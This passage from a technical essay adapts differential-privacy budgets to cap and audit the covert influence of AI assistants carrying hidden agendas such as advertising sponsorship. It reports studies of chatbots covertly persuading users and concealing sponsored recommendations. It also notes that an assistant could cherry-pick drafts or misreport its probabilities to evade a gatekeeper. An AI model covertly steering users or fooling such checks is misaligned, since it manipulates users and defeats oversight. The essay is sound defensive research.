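That rules out this particular prediction, but it doesn't show that small effects fail to add. Each week of covert argument might add only 0.005 nats. It would then take about 180 weeks, or three and a half years, to match one open conversation, and after five years the total would be 1.3 nats, enough to move someone from 50% to 79%. A total of 0.04 nats after eight weeks is consistent with this, but also with people moving slightly in the first week and then stopping, or with each week's effect fading as the next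 arrived. Over ten years with the same assistant, these possibilities would lead to very different amounts of influence.

The conversion rests on three assumptions.

The calculation assumes that everyone starts at 50%. If 80% of people had begun on one side, a fall of 21 percentage points would be 1.02 nats and a fall of one point would be 0.06 nats.

**Everyone responds alike.** This assumption can distort estimates of influence. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, found that talking to a model multiplied a person's odds of agreeing with the model's position by 1.48, which is 0.39 nats. That would raise someone at 50% by almost 10 points, but the average rise was only 3.5, because many people were already so firmly on one side that the same change in odds barely altered their answer. Converting the 3.5 points as if everyone had started at 50% gives 0.14 nats,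 about a third of the study's figure. The study also found no effect when the model gave information instead of arguing for a side.

Changes in log-odds add up for someone who updates by Bayes' rule on independent pieces of evidence. When an assistant makes the same argument every week, the repeats aren't independent evidence, and a sensible listener would discount them.

### Fading, correction and decisions that stay made

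A privacy loss is permanent because nobody can unpublish a noisy count, but changes of mind mostly fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These figures give a rough idea of how the effects of repeated conversations might add up. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month for a year, each has the same immediate effect, and the share remaining falls smoothly from 39% after one month to 15% after ten. At the end of the year, their combined effect is about 3.3 times the immediate effect of one conversation, instead of 12 times. The two percentages come from different experiments with different models, so the exact multiple means little, and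 Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

Other people can also reverse the influence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Belief rose substantially, and later corrections undid the rise. An odometer for influence on beliefs would therefore sometimes have to go down, which a privacy odometer never does.

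The effects of an action can last after the persuasion behind it fades. In another of Hackenburg's experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group. About four and a half months later, the researchers could detect no effect on a new donation, but the charity still had the money from the first one. Votes, resignations and signed contracts can also outlast the opinions behind them, so a budget for decisions would need to add up influence that a budget for beliefs could stop counting once it faded.

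### Where covert influence was large

Professional judgement calls seem far easier to influence than political views. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the participants did not know this. The agent argued honestly for its option, and participants chose it 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

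Here the small pushes did add up. The coin flip for the final recommendation moved people by only 17 points, an estimate too uncertain to rule out chance. But the four earlier coin flips predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, and the sample of 50 people was small. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

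The specialists may have been easier to influence than the voters because they had no settled view on questions such as which method suits a dataset, and because the agent was present when they made each decision. Velez and colleagues' chatbot could argue only when its subject came up, and then against an opinion the user already held.

### Performative power

Economists and computer scientists who study online platforms have a general measure of this kind of influence. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change that it could cause in its users by changing its algorithm:

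P = largest value, over the firm's possible actions f, of (1/N) × Σ E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)].

Here N is the number of users, z(u) is what the investigator measures about user u, such as hours spent watching a type of video, and z_f(u) is its value if the firm took action f. If one change to a video site's recommendations would shift viewing by 5 minutes per user and another by 12, the firm's performative power is at least 12 minutes. An experiment on any single action gives a lower limit, because an untested action might have a larger effect. In Hardt and colleagues' economic model, competition reduces a firm's performative power and personalisation increases it.

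Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured Google's performative power over search clicks. The question mattered legally because the European Commission had fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their results on each search. It recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the page also had advertisements or shopping boxes, the combined loss was 66%. If people would otherwise click the top result 40% of the time, a 42% cut is about 17 percentage points, so Google's performative power over those clicks would be at least 0.17.

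The extension rearranged search results for five months, but it drew a new arrangement for every search. The experiment therefore measured each arrangement's immediate effect and could not show whether people's habits or opinions drifted over time. Hardt and colleagues' definition likewise covers what a firm can do at one point in time.

### Why an average can't replace epsilon

Suppose a chatbot raises support for a policy by one point among 1,000 people who were evenly split. Each person's probability of saying yes might have risen from 50% to 51%, a change of 0.04 nats. Or ten people might have switched from certainly no to certainly yes, a change with no finite epsilon, while the other 990 were unaffected. The average is the same in both cases. An adviser might do the most harm to people like those ten, such as someone in a mental health crisis who takes one remark as permission.

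| Measure | Behaviour of the AI or firm | People | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in an experiment | The versions tested | Average | Average shift |
| Performative power | Largest over all possible actions | Average | Average distance |
| Epsilon | Every pair of neighbouring inputs | Everyone | Largest log-ratio |

Measured effects give a lower limit on ε. By the post-processing rule, if an AI's text satisfies ε-differential privacy with respect to some hidden input, then so do the choices people make after reading it. In Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment, the hidden input was the coin flip. Participants chose a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when it favoured the other. The ratio is about 6, so ε for a single choice must have been at least ln 6 ≈ 1.8, subject to sampling error.

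The same calculation for the covert chatbot gives ln(0.50/0.49), a lower limit of 0.02. Its real epsilon relative to the unmodified chatbot was probably very large, since it kept volunteering arguments that the unmodified one would rarely have written. The experiment can't reveal this because most readers were unmoved. A small measured effect therefore doesn't limit how large epsilon could be.

### A person has no proven sensitivity

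The insurer knew how much noise to add because any one person can change a count by at most 1, which is the count's sensitivity. The equivalent for an adviser would be the most that one message could change anybody's chance of making a particular decision. Nobody has proved such a limit, and human psychology doesn't guarantee one. Nobody can impose one either by capping people's reactions, the way a curator caps salaries before averaging them.

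Testing more people doesn't establish the maximum effect on any one person. Suppose that about 1,050 people used a covert chatbot and none had an extreme reaction. By the statistical rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/1,050, or about 0.29%, at 95% confidence. Among a million users, that would allow up to about 2,900 extreme reactions. This limit applies only to people and messages similar to those in the test, and an AI with an aim of its own could choose different messages.

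A limit on what the adviser may say avoids the problem, because the post-processing argument holds for every reader, however suggestible. But the limit has to be strict enough for the most easily swayed person, so it would also restrict answers to the many people whom the covert chatbot did not sway in eight weeks.

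## An epsilon for an assistant that may have an agenda

A budget could limit only the part of an assistant's advice that comes from an *agenda*, meaning an aim the user did not ask it to serve. Suppose two versions of an assistant know the same facts, and only one has a sponsor. If they would write nearly the same things, the sponsor has little effect on the user, however much the advice itself changes the user's mind.

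Advertising revenue already gives companies a reason to give assistants agendas. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended adverts to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in about $100 million a year. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* lists "answer independence" as a principle, and OpenAI says on a help page that the adverts run on separate systems and that advertisers cannot alter ChatGPT's answers. In differential privacy's terms, OpenAI is promising an ε of zero for its advertisers' agendas, meaning that they have no effect on the answers.

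### What a sponsor did to people's choice of book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how a sponsor's agenda affects real choices in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 frequent readers to pick an e-book from a catalogue of Kindle titles, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, and 22.4% of them chose a sponsored book. The others talked to a chat assistant running on one of five leading models, with instructions that varied by group.

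The sponsored books were a random fifth, so an assistant that ignored sponsorship would lead people to one of them 20% of the time on average. The logarithm of the ratio of each group's share to 20% is therefore a lower limit on ε, as it was for the coin flip in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment.

| Assistant's instructions | Chose a sponsored book | ε is at least | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
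|---|---|---|---|
| Show sponsored books first, describe them neutrally | 26.8% | 0.29 | 3.6% |
| Persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 1.12 | 17.9% |
| Persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 1.02 | 35.1% |
| Persuade, and conceal it | 40.7% | 0.71 | 9.5% |

These limits are subject to sampling error, which could lower the 0.71 to about 0.59. Even so, one conversation about a book used as much epsilon as a careful database curator might allow for a person's whole record. Only 14.6% of the people who met the concealed version reported noticing any bias, so users could not track this influence themselves. The labels and the warning had no statistically significant effect on what people chose.

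### Two versions of one assistant

To define an epsilon for agendas, treat the assistant as a mechanism whose inputs are its agenda and whatever the user writes. Two versions are neighbours if they have different agendas but the same knowledge, the same published rules and the same user. The assistant satisfies ε if, for every pair of agendas A and B on a stated list, every way a user might behave and every set S of possible conversations,

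Pr[conversation ∈ S | agenda A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[conversation ∈ S | agenda B].

The list would normally include having no agenda. If every agenda is within ε of having none, any two are within 2ε of each other.

The assistant's random choice of words plays the role that Laplace noise played for the insurer. If the assistant instead always gives its top-ranked answer, ε is zero only when the agenda never changes a word. If the agenda changes even one word in any answer, the ratio is infinite and no finite ε satisfies the definition.

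The definition also needs the words "every way a user might behave." *Just Ask for a Table* found that a user could defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models with a request of about thirty tokens. A test that used only such requests would give a small ε for an assistant that steers everyone who doesn't make them.

Nobody seems to have published this definition for an AI adviser's aims, so the application is untested, but all its parts already exist. Since the 1980s, computer-security specialists have used *noninterference*, which means that a secret input must not affect what outsiders can see. *Formal Verification of Differential Privacy for Interactive Systems* (Tschantz, Kaynar and Datta, 2011) combined it with differential privacy as "differential noninterference", which tolerates small effects. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) explains that the same analysis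 works with the roles reversed, so that an untrusted input must not affect a trusted output. An adviser's agenda is such an untrusted input. The version for conversations comes from Lyu, who applies the hidden-bit game to whole transcripts, and here the hidden bit is the agenda.

The closest earlier proposal concerns social media. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, consider rules that require a feed algorithm to behave similarly on certain pairs of inputs. For instance, articles with medical advice on COVID-19 should be similar for left-leaning and right-leaning users. An auditor runs the algorithm on both inputs and tests whether the two feeds could have come from the same source. Cen and Shah prove that if the algorithm passes, nobody could reliably tell the two inputs apart from the decisions of people who read the feeds, at least when the feeds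 are long. Their pairs differ in the user's traits, though, and the auditor compares one pair of feeds at a time without adding up a total. (They also use the letter ε for something else, the auditor's rate of false alarms.)

### From answers to decisions

In a conversation, the user writes u₁, the assistant answers y₁, the user writes u₂, and so on. The probability of the whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each given everything before it. Write U for the user's probabilities, and A and B for those of the two versions of the assistant. The ratio for two exchanges is

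[U(u₁) × A(y₁) × U(u₂) × A(y₂)] / [U(u₁) × B(y₁) × U(u₂) × B(y₂)].

The user can't see the agenda and reacts only to the text, so the U terms are the same in the numerator and denominator and cancel. This leaves r₁ × r₂, the product of the ratios for the two answers. As in basic composition, the epsilons of the answers add up to a limit for the whole conversation. The argument still holds if the assistant has private notes or a plan that the user never sees, as long as each ratio is calculated from the visible conversation alone, averaging over the plans the assistant might have had.

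Now take any outcome, such as signing a contract, and let g(c) be the chance that it happens after conversation c. Then

Pr[signs | A] = Σ A(c) × g(c) ≤ e^ε × Σ B(c) × g(c) = e^ε × Pr[signs | B].

This is the post-processing rule, and it holds for any g, no matter how persuadable the user is. It also covers effects well beyond the conversation, such as what the user later tells a brother or whether the brother invests.

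The proof covers only influence through the answers. A sponsor may also buy a banner next to the chat, change the order of the products on the screen or advertise on television. The limit doesn't apply to those channels unless they count as part of the assistant's output. OpenAI shows its adverts below ChatGPT's responses, so even if the answers have an ε of zero, an advert can still change what somebody buys.

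### What a total of 1 allows

Suppose the total influence budget for one person is ε. The table shows how much more likely an outcome can be when the assistant has an agenda than when it has none.

| Total ε | A one-in-a-million outcome | A 1% outcome | An even choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 in a million | 1.01% | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 in a million | 1.11% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 2.72 in a million | 2.72% | 82% |
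| 3 | 20 in a million | 20% | 97.5% |

For rare outcomes, the limit is just the original probability times e^ε. For an even choice, the tighter limit comes from the opposite outcome. At ε = 1 the chance of refusing can fall from 50% to no less than 50%/e, or 18%, so the chance of accepting can't exceed 82%. (The earlier table of odds gave 73% for a 50% belief at ε = 1. That was an observer's belief about which of two datasets was real, which is a different quantity.)

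A total epsilon of 1 therefore protects well against rare disasters but only weakly protects close decisions. In the bookshop, where the baseline was 20%, it would have capped the sponsored share at 54%, compared with the 61% that the openly persuasive assistant reached.

Spreading the same total over a year of 10,000 answers gives a different result. If the epsilons simply add, each answer gets 0.0001. With Rényi accounting and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula in Steinke gives a total ρ of about 0.0175 and each answer gets about 0.0019, nearly nineteen times as much. But an agenda that has to work through 10,000 tiny pushes can't exploit them as well as one big push, because the log-ratios partly cancel. For the same total of 1:

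| How the assistant uses the total | Limit per answer | A one-in-a-million outcome | An even choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a single answer | 1 | 2.7 in a million | 82% |
| 10,000 answers, epsilons added | 0.0001 | 1.05 in a million | 50.5% |
| 10,000 answers, Rényi accounting | 0.0019 | 2.6 in a million | 59% |

The figures for the even choice in the last two rows come from the KL divergence, which is at most ε²/2 per answer. The totals are at most 0.00005 and 0.0175 nats, and these limits apply to decisions, as the KL limits on text do. So a cap on each answer protects ordinary decisions much better than the total ε alone suggests.

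### Why a δ of one in a million is too large

A δ of 10⁻⁶ is a normal choice for a database, but here it is as large as the probability of the harm in question. The factor e^ε could raise an outcome's probability from one in a million to 2.7 in a million, and δ could add another one in a million. If the assistant would never cause an outcome without its agenda, δ could still raise that outcome's probability from zero to one in a million. With a separate guarantee for each of 100 million users, that allows about 100 disasters that would not have happened without the agenda.

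Lowering δ reduces the ε allowed per answer surprisingly little, because δ enters the formula only through the square root of a logarithm. At δ = 10⁻¹², each of the 10,000 answers can still have an ε of 0.0013, compared with 0.0019 before. With the same 100 million users, the allowance for failures would then be 0.0001 people.

The conversion to ε and δ isn't necessary here anyway. If the Rényi total at order α is D, then an outcome with probability q in one version has at most

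(e^D × q)^((α−1)/α)

in the other. With 0.0019 per answer, D is 0.0175 × α, which at α = 28 comes to 0.49. Putting in q = 10⁻⁶ gives 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, the figure in the table. At a slightly higher order, an outcome of one in a billion can rise to 3.3 in a billion. There is no δ in this formula, so an outcome with a probability of zero stays at zero.

### How large a commission fits

An ε of 0.0019 per answer is a tight limit, and it can be expressed as a limit on a sponsor's commission. Under a KL penalty with weight β, as noted earlier, the best policy multiplies each answer's baseline probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. If a sponsor adds a bonus of between 0 and c to the reward for any answer, the answer's weight grows by a factor of at most e^(c/β), and the rescaling divides by at most the same factor. The ratio of an answer's probability with the bonus to its probability without it therefore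 stays between e^(−c/β) and e^(c/β), so ε is c/β. Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar used essentially this argument in 2007 for their *exponential mechanism*, which chooses among outputs, such as words, that can't have noise added to them directly.

In the example of the political question, the user valued one reply at 2 and the other at 1, with β = 1. The limit would then cap the bonus at 0.0019, about 0.2% of the difference between the replies. A real model only approximates the best policy, so its actual ε could be higher. For the bookshop, the limit would let one answer raise the sponsored share from 20% to 20.04%. No sponsor would pay for that, and the budget in effect bans agendas that a company adds on purpose. An allowance above zero makes sense mainly for agendas that the developers didn't intend and can't fully remove.

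### Useful advice is influence

Comparing the assistant with and without an agenda mostly avoids using up the budget on good advice. Suppose someone plans to put £50,000 into shares in one company, and the assistant explains the risk so well that their chance of going ahead drops from 90% to 10%. If the assistant would explain it the same way with or without an agenda, the ratio is 1 and the conversation uses none of the budget. A limit on deviation from a baseline adviser and Thresholdout's count of corrections both lack this advantage.

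But the advantage depends on what counts as an agenda, and most people would want an assistant to have some aims that users never asked for. Harm minimisation, for example, is one of the five values in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, and somebody who wants help with a poison did not ask for it. If a version without that value sometimes gave the recipe and the normal version never did, the ratio would be infinite, so the definition gives neighbouring versions the same published rules. This exemption creates a loophole, because a company could publish its sponsorship as a rule and take it off the list. Publishing an agenda is a poor reason to stop counting it, since 55.5% of people chose sponsored books despite the bookshop's labels.

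### When aims and facts run together

The definition assumes that somebody can change the assistant's aims without changing its knowledge. Salvi and colleagues could do this because their assistant's agenda was a set of instructions. It is harder when the agenda affects what the assistant knows.

If an assistant looks things up, its agenda might lead it to search for praise of the sponsor's fund and not for complaints. The budget can account for this, since each search is something the assistant writes and so counts as an answer that uses some of the budget. The search engine's replies cancel in the ratio, just as the user's messages do, as long as the search engine itself doesn't respond to the agenda.

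Knowledge from training is harder to handle. Suppose a bank trains an assistant on its own research, which covers the bank's funds thoroughly and its rivals' funds hardly at all. The assistant would rate the bank's funds more highly even if nobody had told it to sell them. A comparison that holds knowledge fixed would give an ε of zero. A regulator worried about the bank's influence would have to compare the assistant with one trained on independent research, but then every honest difference between the two bodies of research would also count against the budget. The mathematical definition doesn't settle which differences to count, so whoever sets the budget has to decide.

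Changing one thing can accidentally change another. Tschantz and colleagues analysed a database with limited storage and found that it leaked twice as much as adding up the leakage from each answer would suggest. An extra record could take the last free slot and keep out someone else's, so two inputs that differed by one record could leave stored data that differed by two. Assistants also have limited room for text. If a sponsor's instructions push out the user's earlier message about a nut allergy, the versions with and without those instructions also differ in whether they have that message.

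### Faults that both versions share

An ε of zero means only that the agenda makes no difference to the advice. If the assistant would recommend the same terrible pension with or without the agenda, the ratio is 1 and the recommendation uses none of the budget, but the user would still lose money.

This is most serious if the company that writes the list of agendas also has an aim that every version shares. If the bookshop's list contained only different sponsors, swapping one for another would reveal any favouritism between publishers, but not an assistant that pushed everybody to buy something. Salvi and colleagues checked for that effect separately, by offering people a dollar instead of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

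A company's good intentions don't rule out an agenda in its assistant either. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company's public commitments cover its intention to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. A developer could keep such a commitment, still train on users' approval, and end up with an assistant that flatters people. An ε would measure the assistant's answers instead of its developer's intentions, but it would detect the flattery only if the list included a version of the assistant that doesn't flatter, and in that case nobody would have one ready to compare.

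### Other comparisons

Two alternatives avoid the need for a list of agendas. One is to compare the assistant's answer with no answer. Privacy researchers considered a similar comparison before Dwork replaced it with one between neighbouring datasets. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) recounts the statistician Tore Dalenius's proposal that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without access to it.

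Like Dalenius's demand, a budget that compares answers with silence forbids usefulness. Suppose someone asks whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat, and half of such people would eat it if they got no reply. A clear warning reduces this to one in a thousand, a log-ratio of 6.2. A total budget of 1 would not allow the chance of eating it to fall below 18%. The comparison would also have to use what people do instead of what the assistant writes, because silence never produces the text of an answer, so the ratio for the text is infinite. That brings back the problem that nobody has a proven limit on human reactions. Such a budget may still suit the few subjects on which a user wants no influence at all, such as their religion.

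Another option is to compare the AI with a human adviser, as quantilizers and KL penalties do. This covers agendas that nobody thought to list. But the AI then uses up budget by giving better advice than the human, and also by writing differently. If the wording differs by an average of 0.05 nats per word, a 300-word answer uses 15 nats through wording alone. Two versions of one assistant share a style, so nearly all of the likelihood ratio between them comes from the agenda.

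A human baseline also has faults. In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) propose that a platform's feed should stay close to a *baseline feed*, such as posts in time order from the accounts the user chose to follow. They acknowledge that if someone enjoys conspiracy theories, the baseline will contain them and the platform may go on showing them. They accept this because the alternative is for lawmakers or platforms to decide what is acceptable. An adviser's users could also choose their own baselines; one might name a union representative and another an accountant.

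*Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) analyses both a reference feed and a comparison of users who are identical except for one property, such as ethnicity. The table lists these options alongside the agenda comparison.

| What the budget compares | What is free | What uses the budget | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agendas | Advice that both versions would give | Anything the agenda changes | Shared faults and unlisted agendas |
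| An answer and silence | Answers that change nothing | All useful advice | Harm from withholding help |
| The AI and a human adviser | Whatever the human would write | Better advice and a different style | The human's own faults |
| Two users who differ in one trait | Treating them alike | Tailoring advice to the trait | An agenda that pushes everyone the same way |

A regulator could use more than one of these. Comparing users would reveal an assistant that gave different voting advice to old and young people, and comparing agendas would reveal one that gave everyone the same advice on a sponsor's behalf.

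### One agenda, a hundred million users

All the limits so far protect one person. Suppose each person has a total ε of 0.01 for an election, so the assistant can raise a 50% chance of voting for a candidate to at most 50.5%. Across 100 million voters who each start at 50%, an assistant with an agenda could change about half a million votes.

The group bound doesn't help, since 100 million people times an epsilon of 0.01 is an epsilon of a million. Nissim and colleagues accepted that weakness to allow research on populations, but an adviser with an agenda may be trying to influence the population.

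The remedy is to treat the election as one outcome and count all the conversations against a single ε budget. Composition still works, since Lyu's theorem covers simultaneous conversations. If each of the 100 million people gets ten relevant answers, there are a billion answers. For a shared total of ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶, the limit under Rényi accounting is about ε = 0.000006 per answer. The agenda could then change at most about 900 votes on average, well within the random variation of about 5,000 votes in 100 million independent coin flips.

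| Account | Total ε | Votes an agenda could change |
|---|---|---|
| One for each person | 0.01 | about 500,000 |
| One shared by everybody | 1 | about 900 |

The shared account's total is a hundred times as large, yet it allows only about one five-hundredth as many changed votes. This fits the argument in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) that what a budget covers, and for how long, matters more than its exact value. A company that announced an influence budget of 0.01 would tell the public very little unless it also said whether the figure applied to a conversation, a person's year or a country's election.

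The leak that makes the population hard to protect also makes the agenda easier to detect. No single user could notice a push from 50% to 50.5%, but comparing 180,000 users of the assistant with 180,000 users of a version without the agenda would show a gap of about three standard deviations.

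## Enforcing an influence budget on a deployed assistant

An outside party, the gatekeeper, should compare the two versions, not the company whose assistant is under suspicion. An assistant that may have an agenda can't act as its own curator, because if it drew its own random numbers, it could write twenty drafts and send the one that suited its sponsor. It could also make a heavily biased answer look ordinary by misreporting its own probabilities. The gatekeeper would therefore have to do the randomising and the measuring, and cut the assistant off when the budget ran out.

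### A gate between the assistant and the user

Copyright researchers have already developed much of the method for enforcing an influence budget. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) presents CP-k, an algorithm meant to stop a model from reproducing a protected work in its training data. CP-k draws an answer from the model and computes the answer's probability under the model and under each of a set of reference models, at least one of which never saw the work. It releases the answer only if the log of the ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's is at most k for every reference model, and otherwise draws again.

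An influence gate could compare the assistant with one trusted reference model and track how much of the user's influence budget remains. The gatekeeper runs the assistant and the reference model on its own machines, gives the user a starting balance of, say, 1 nat, and handles each message as follows.

1. It draws a draft answer from the assistant, using its own random numbers.
2. It calculates how likely the draft was under the assistant and under the reference model, which only scores the draft and writes nothing.
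3. It takes the logarithm of the ratio, counting a negative result as zero.
4. If the balance covers that amount, the user gets the draft and the balance falls.
5. If not, the gatekeeper withholds the draft.

Suppose someone asks which fund to choose, and the assistant names its sponsor's fund. It gives that answer 30% of the time, and the reference model gives it 20% of the time. The log-ratio is ln 1.5, or 0.41, so the balance falls from 1 to 0.59. On a later question, the probabilities are 50% and 20%. The log-ratio is 0.92, which exceeds the balance, so the gatekeeper withholds the answer. Whatever the assistant's agenda, any series of answers that the gatekeeper lets through is at most e times as likely as it would have been from the reference model. The cap doesn't cover what people do because the gatekeeper withheld an answer.

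Replacing a rejected draft with another answer at step 5 weakens the cap, though most people would prefer that to silence. Suppose the limit for one answer is 0.1 nats and the gate rejects one draft in ten. If the gatekeeper refuses to answer, the limit stays at 0.1. If it redraws until a draft passes, the probability of the rejected drafts is spread over the remaining answers, and the limit rises to 0.21 by the theorem in Vyas and colleagues' paper. If it sends the reference model's own answer instead, the limit rises to 0.19, because the same answer can then reach the user either as an accepted draft or as a replacement for a rejected one.

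The gatekeeper also needs a copy of the assistant, which most companies keep secret. And many assistants write private reasoning before they answer, so the probability of an answer is an average over every train of thought that could have led to it, which nobody can calculate exactly. Vyas and colleagues had the same difficulty with an image generator, which produces a picture through a long series of small steps, so they scored the whole series instead. A cap on the series also caps the picture, but it had to be very loose, at 500 bits (about 350 nats).

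### Why free text empties the account

Ordinary prose would use up the balance even without hidden reasoning. Vyas and colleagues trained two language models of the same design on separate halves of a dataset and combined them. The limit on how far the combined model could depart from either one averaged 0.23 bits per token for models with 350 million parameters and 0.51 bits for models with 125 million. Over a 1,000-token answer, that adds up to 160 to 350 nats. At the lower rate, a balance of 1 nat would last about six tokens. Charging for the average log-ratio instead of the largest would reduce the 160 nats to about 40. Models from two different companies would probably differ more than these did.

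Such numbers are acceptable for copyright. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a model would produce any particular small image by accident with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so an exact copy remains practically impossible even if that probability is multiplied by 2⁵⁰¹. For advice, such numbers are too large. If the reference model would lead 20% of people to move their pensions, any cap above ln 5 (about 1.6 nats) allows the assistant to lead all of them to do so.

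The running total of influence also has to carry over from one message to the next. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) points out that a limit on each prompt gives no guarantee over many prompts, and that a model that stays within the limit can still help someone copy a work word for word.

### Cheaper ways to answer

Most of those 160 nats come from wording that has nothing to do with any agenda, so an obvious remedy is to have the reference model write the explanation. The assistant, like a low-bandwidth oracle, could choose only from a short menu, such as "switch", "stay" or "see an adviser", and the reference model could then write the explanation from the user's question and that verdict. Under the post-processing rule, the explanation uses no additional budget, however long it is. But the reference model may not know the assistant's real reason and might invent a plausible one.

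Alternatively, the reference model could write two complete answers and let the assistant pick one, much like a quantilizer that keeps the best of several draws. This uses at most 0.69 nats, however long the answers are, but a year of 10,000 answers allows only 0.0019 nats per answer. To stay within that limit, the gatekeeper could let the assistant choose on about one in every 530 questions and choose at random on the rest, but then the user would in effect be talking to the reference model.

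The algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines several models using only the number that are safe, without identifying which ones. Suppose three models would advise someone to sign a contract with probabilities of 20%, 25% and 95%, and at least two of the three are safe. The algorithm draws an answer from one model at random. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all three. If it rejects every draft in R rounds, it gives no answer. With four rounds, it outputs "sign" about 35% of the time, "don't sign" 63%, and nothing 2%. Picking a model at random would have produced "sign" 47% of the time. In general, the risk of any bad output is at most R times the average risk of the safe models.

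In a test with images, one of three sources hid a 20-digit card number in every picture. Over 30 prompts the algorithm never released one of those pictures. It gave no answer 37% of the time with one round and always answered with four rounds. The pictures were easy to separate because the other models would almost never have produced the hidden number. Long free text is harder, since even safe models may overlap so little in the text they are likely to produce that the algorithm almost always gives no answer. Kalai and colleagues note that this problem largely disappears for yes-or-no questions. The dishonest model's influence also adds up over repeated questions. With R rounds, the limit for one answer is log₂(R + 1) bits. For four rounds that is 1.6 nats, more than the whole balance.

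Another approach adds noise only where models disagree. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) did this in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* to hide which private documents a language model had learned from. They trained 128 versions of a small model, each on a different selection of the documents, and secretly chose one as the real version. For each token, a public model proposes 200 candidates and all 128 versions vote. If they agree, the token reveals nothing about which version is real, so it needs no noise. Otherwise the system adds noise to the real version's vote. Every token uses a fixed amount of a budget, and once the budget is used up, the user gets the public model's tokens. An adviser's gatekeeper could do the same with versions that have different agendas.

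This kept 74% of the improvement from the private documents, under a limit so strict that after a million tokens an attacker could correctly guess whether a given document was in the training data at most 51.08% of the time. An earlier method, PMixED, moves every answer towards the public model by a preset amount. At equal protection, PMixED kept at most 56% of the possible improvement, while the voting system kept 98%. By a million tokens, PMixED kept between 1% and 3%.

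However, the limit is an average, so a rare, large push could still fall within it. The limit also did not restrict content that many versions shared. The system emitted a planted secret at the same rate whether or not the real version had memorised it.

In *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024) improved PMixED by calculating privacy loss from the measured difference between the private and public models instead of the worst case. When the private models differ too much from the public one, their system uses the public model for that token. This cut the privacy loss sixteenfold, with a total ε of 5.25 for almost 100,000 tokens. In privacy work such a running total has to stay secret, because it depends on the private data. An adviser's running total of influence could be public, since a user who learned from it that the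 assistant had an agenda would only be better off.

All these schemes keep the user's answers close in quality to the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong and the assistant gets 5% wrong. With a two-sided limit of ε for each answer, the error rate can't fall below 20%/e^ε, which is 19.96% at ε = 0.0019 and 18.1% at ε = 0.1. Reaching 5% takes 1.39 nats per question. If the reference were a copy of the assistant with no agenda, greater accuracy wouldn't count against the budget, but anyone who had such a copy could simply deploy it.

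### Testing from outside

An auditor could instead check the answers for signs of an agenda without altering them. As Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) stress in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, statistical tests can catch a violation of differential privacy but can't prove that a system satisfies it, because the guarantee covers every pair of neighbouring inputs and every possible output.

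The standard auditing method is easy to apply to an assistant. The auditor trains two assistants that are alike except that one has a planted agenda, such as favouring a particular fund, and asks both the same questions. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes how to turn a test's error rates into a lower limit on ε, much as the bookshop experiment's results gave one.

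Detecting a small ε takes many answers. At ε = 0.0019, someone who reads one answer and guesses which of the two assistants wrote it can be right at most 50.05% of the time. In the easiest case, the auditor knows which recommendation the agenda favours and how often the clean version gives it. If the clean version gives it 49.95% of the time and the version with the agenda gives it 50.05% of the time, the gap reaches one standard error after about 1/ε² answers.

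| ε per answer | Best possible guessing | Answers for a gap of one standard error | Three standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 100 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 0.0019 | 50.05% | 277,000 | 2.5 million |

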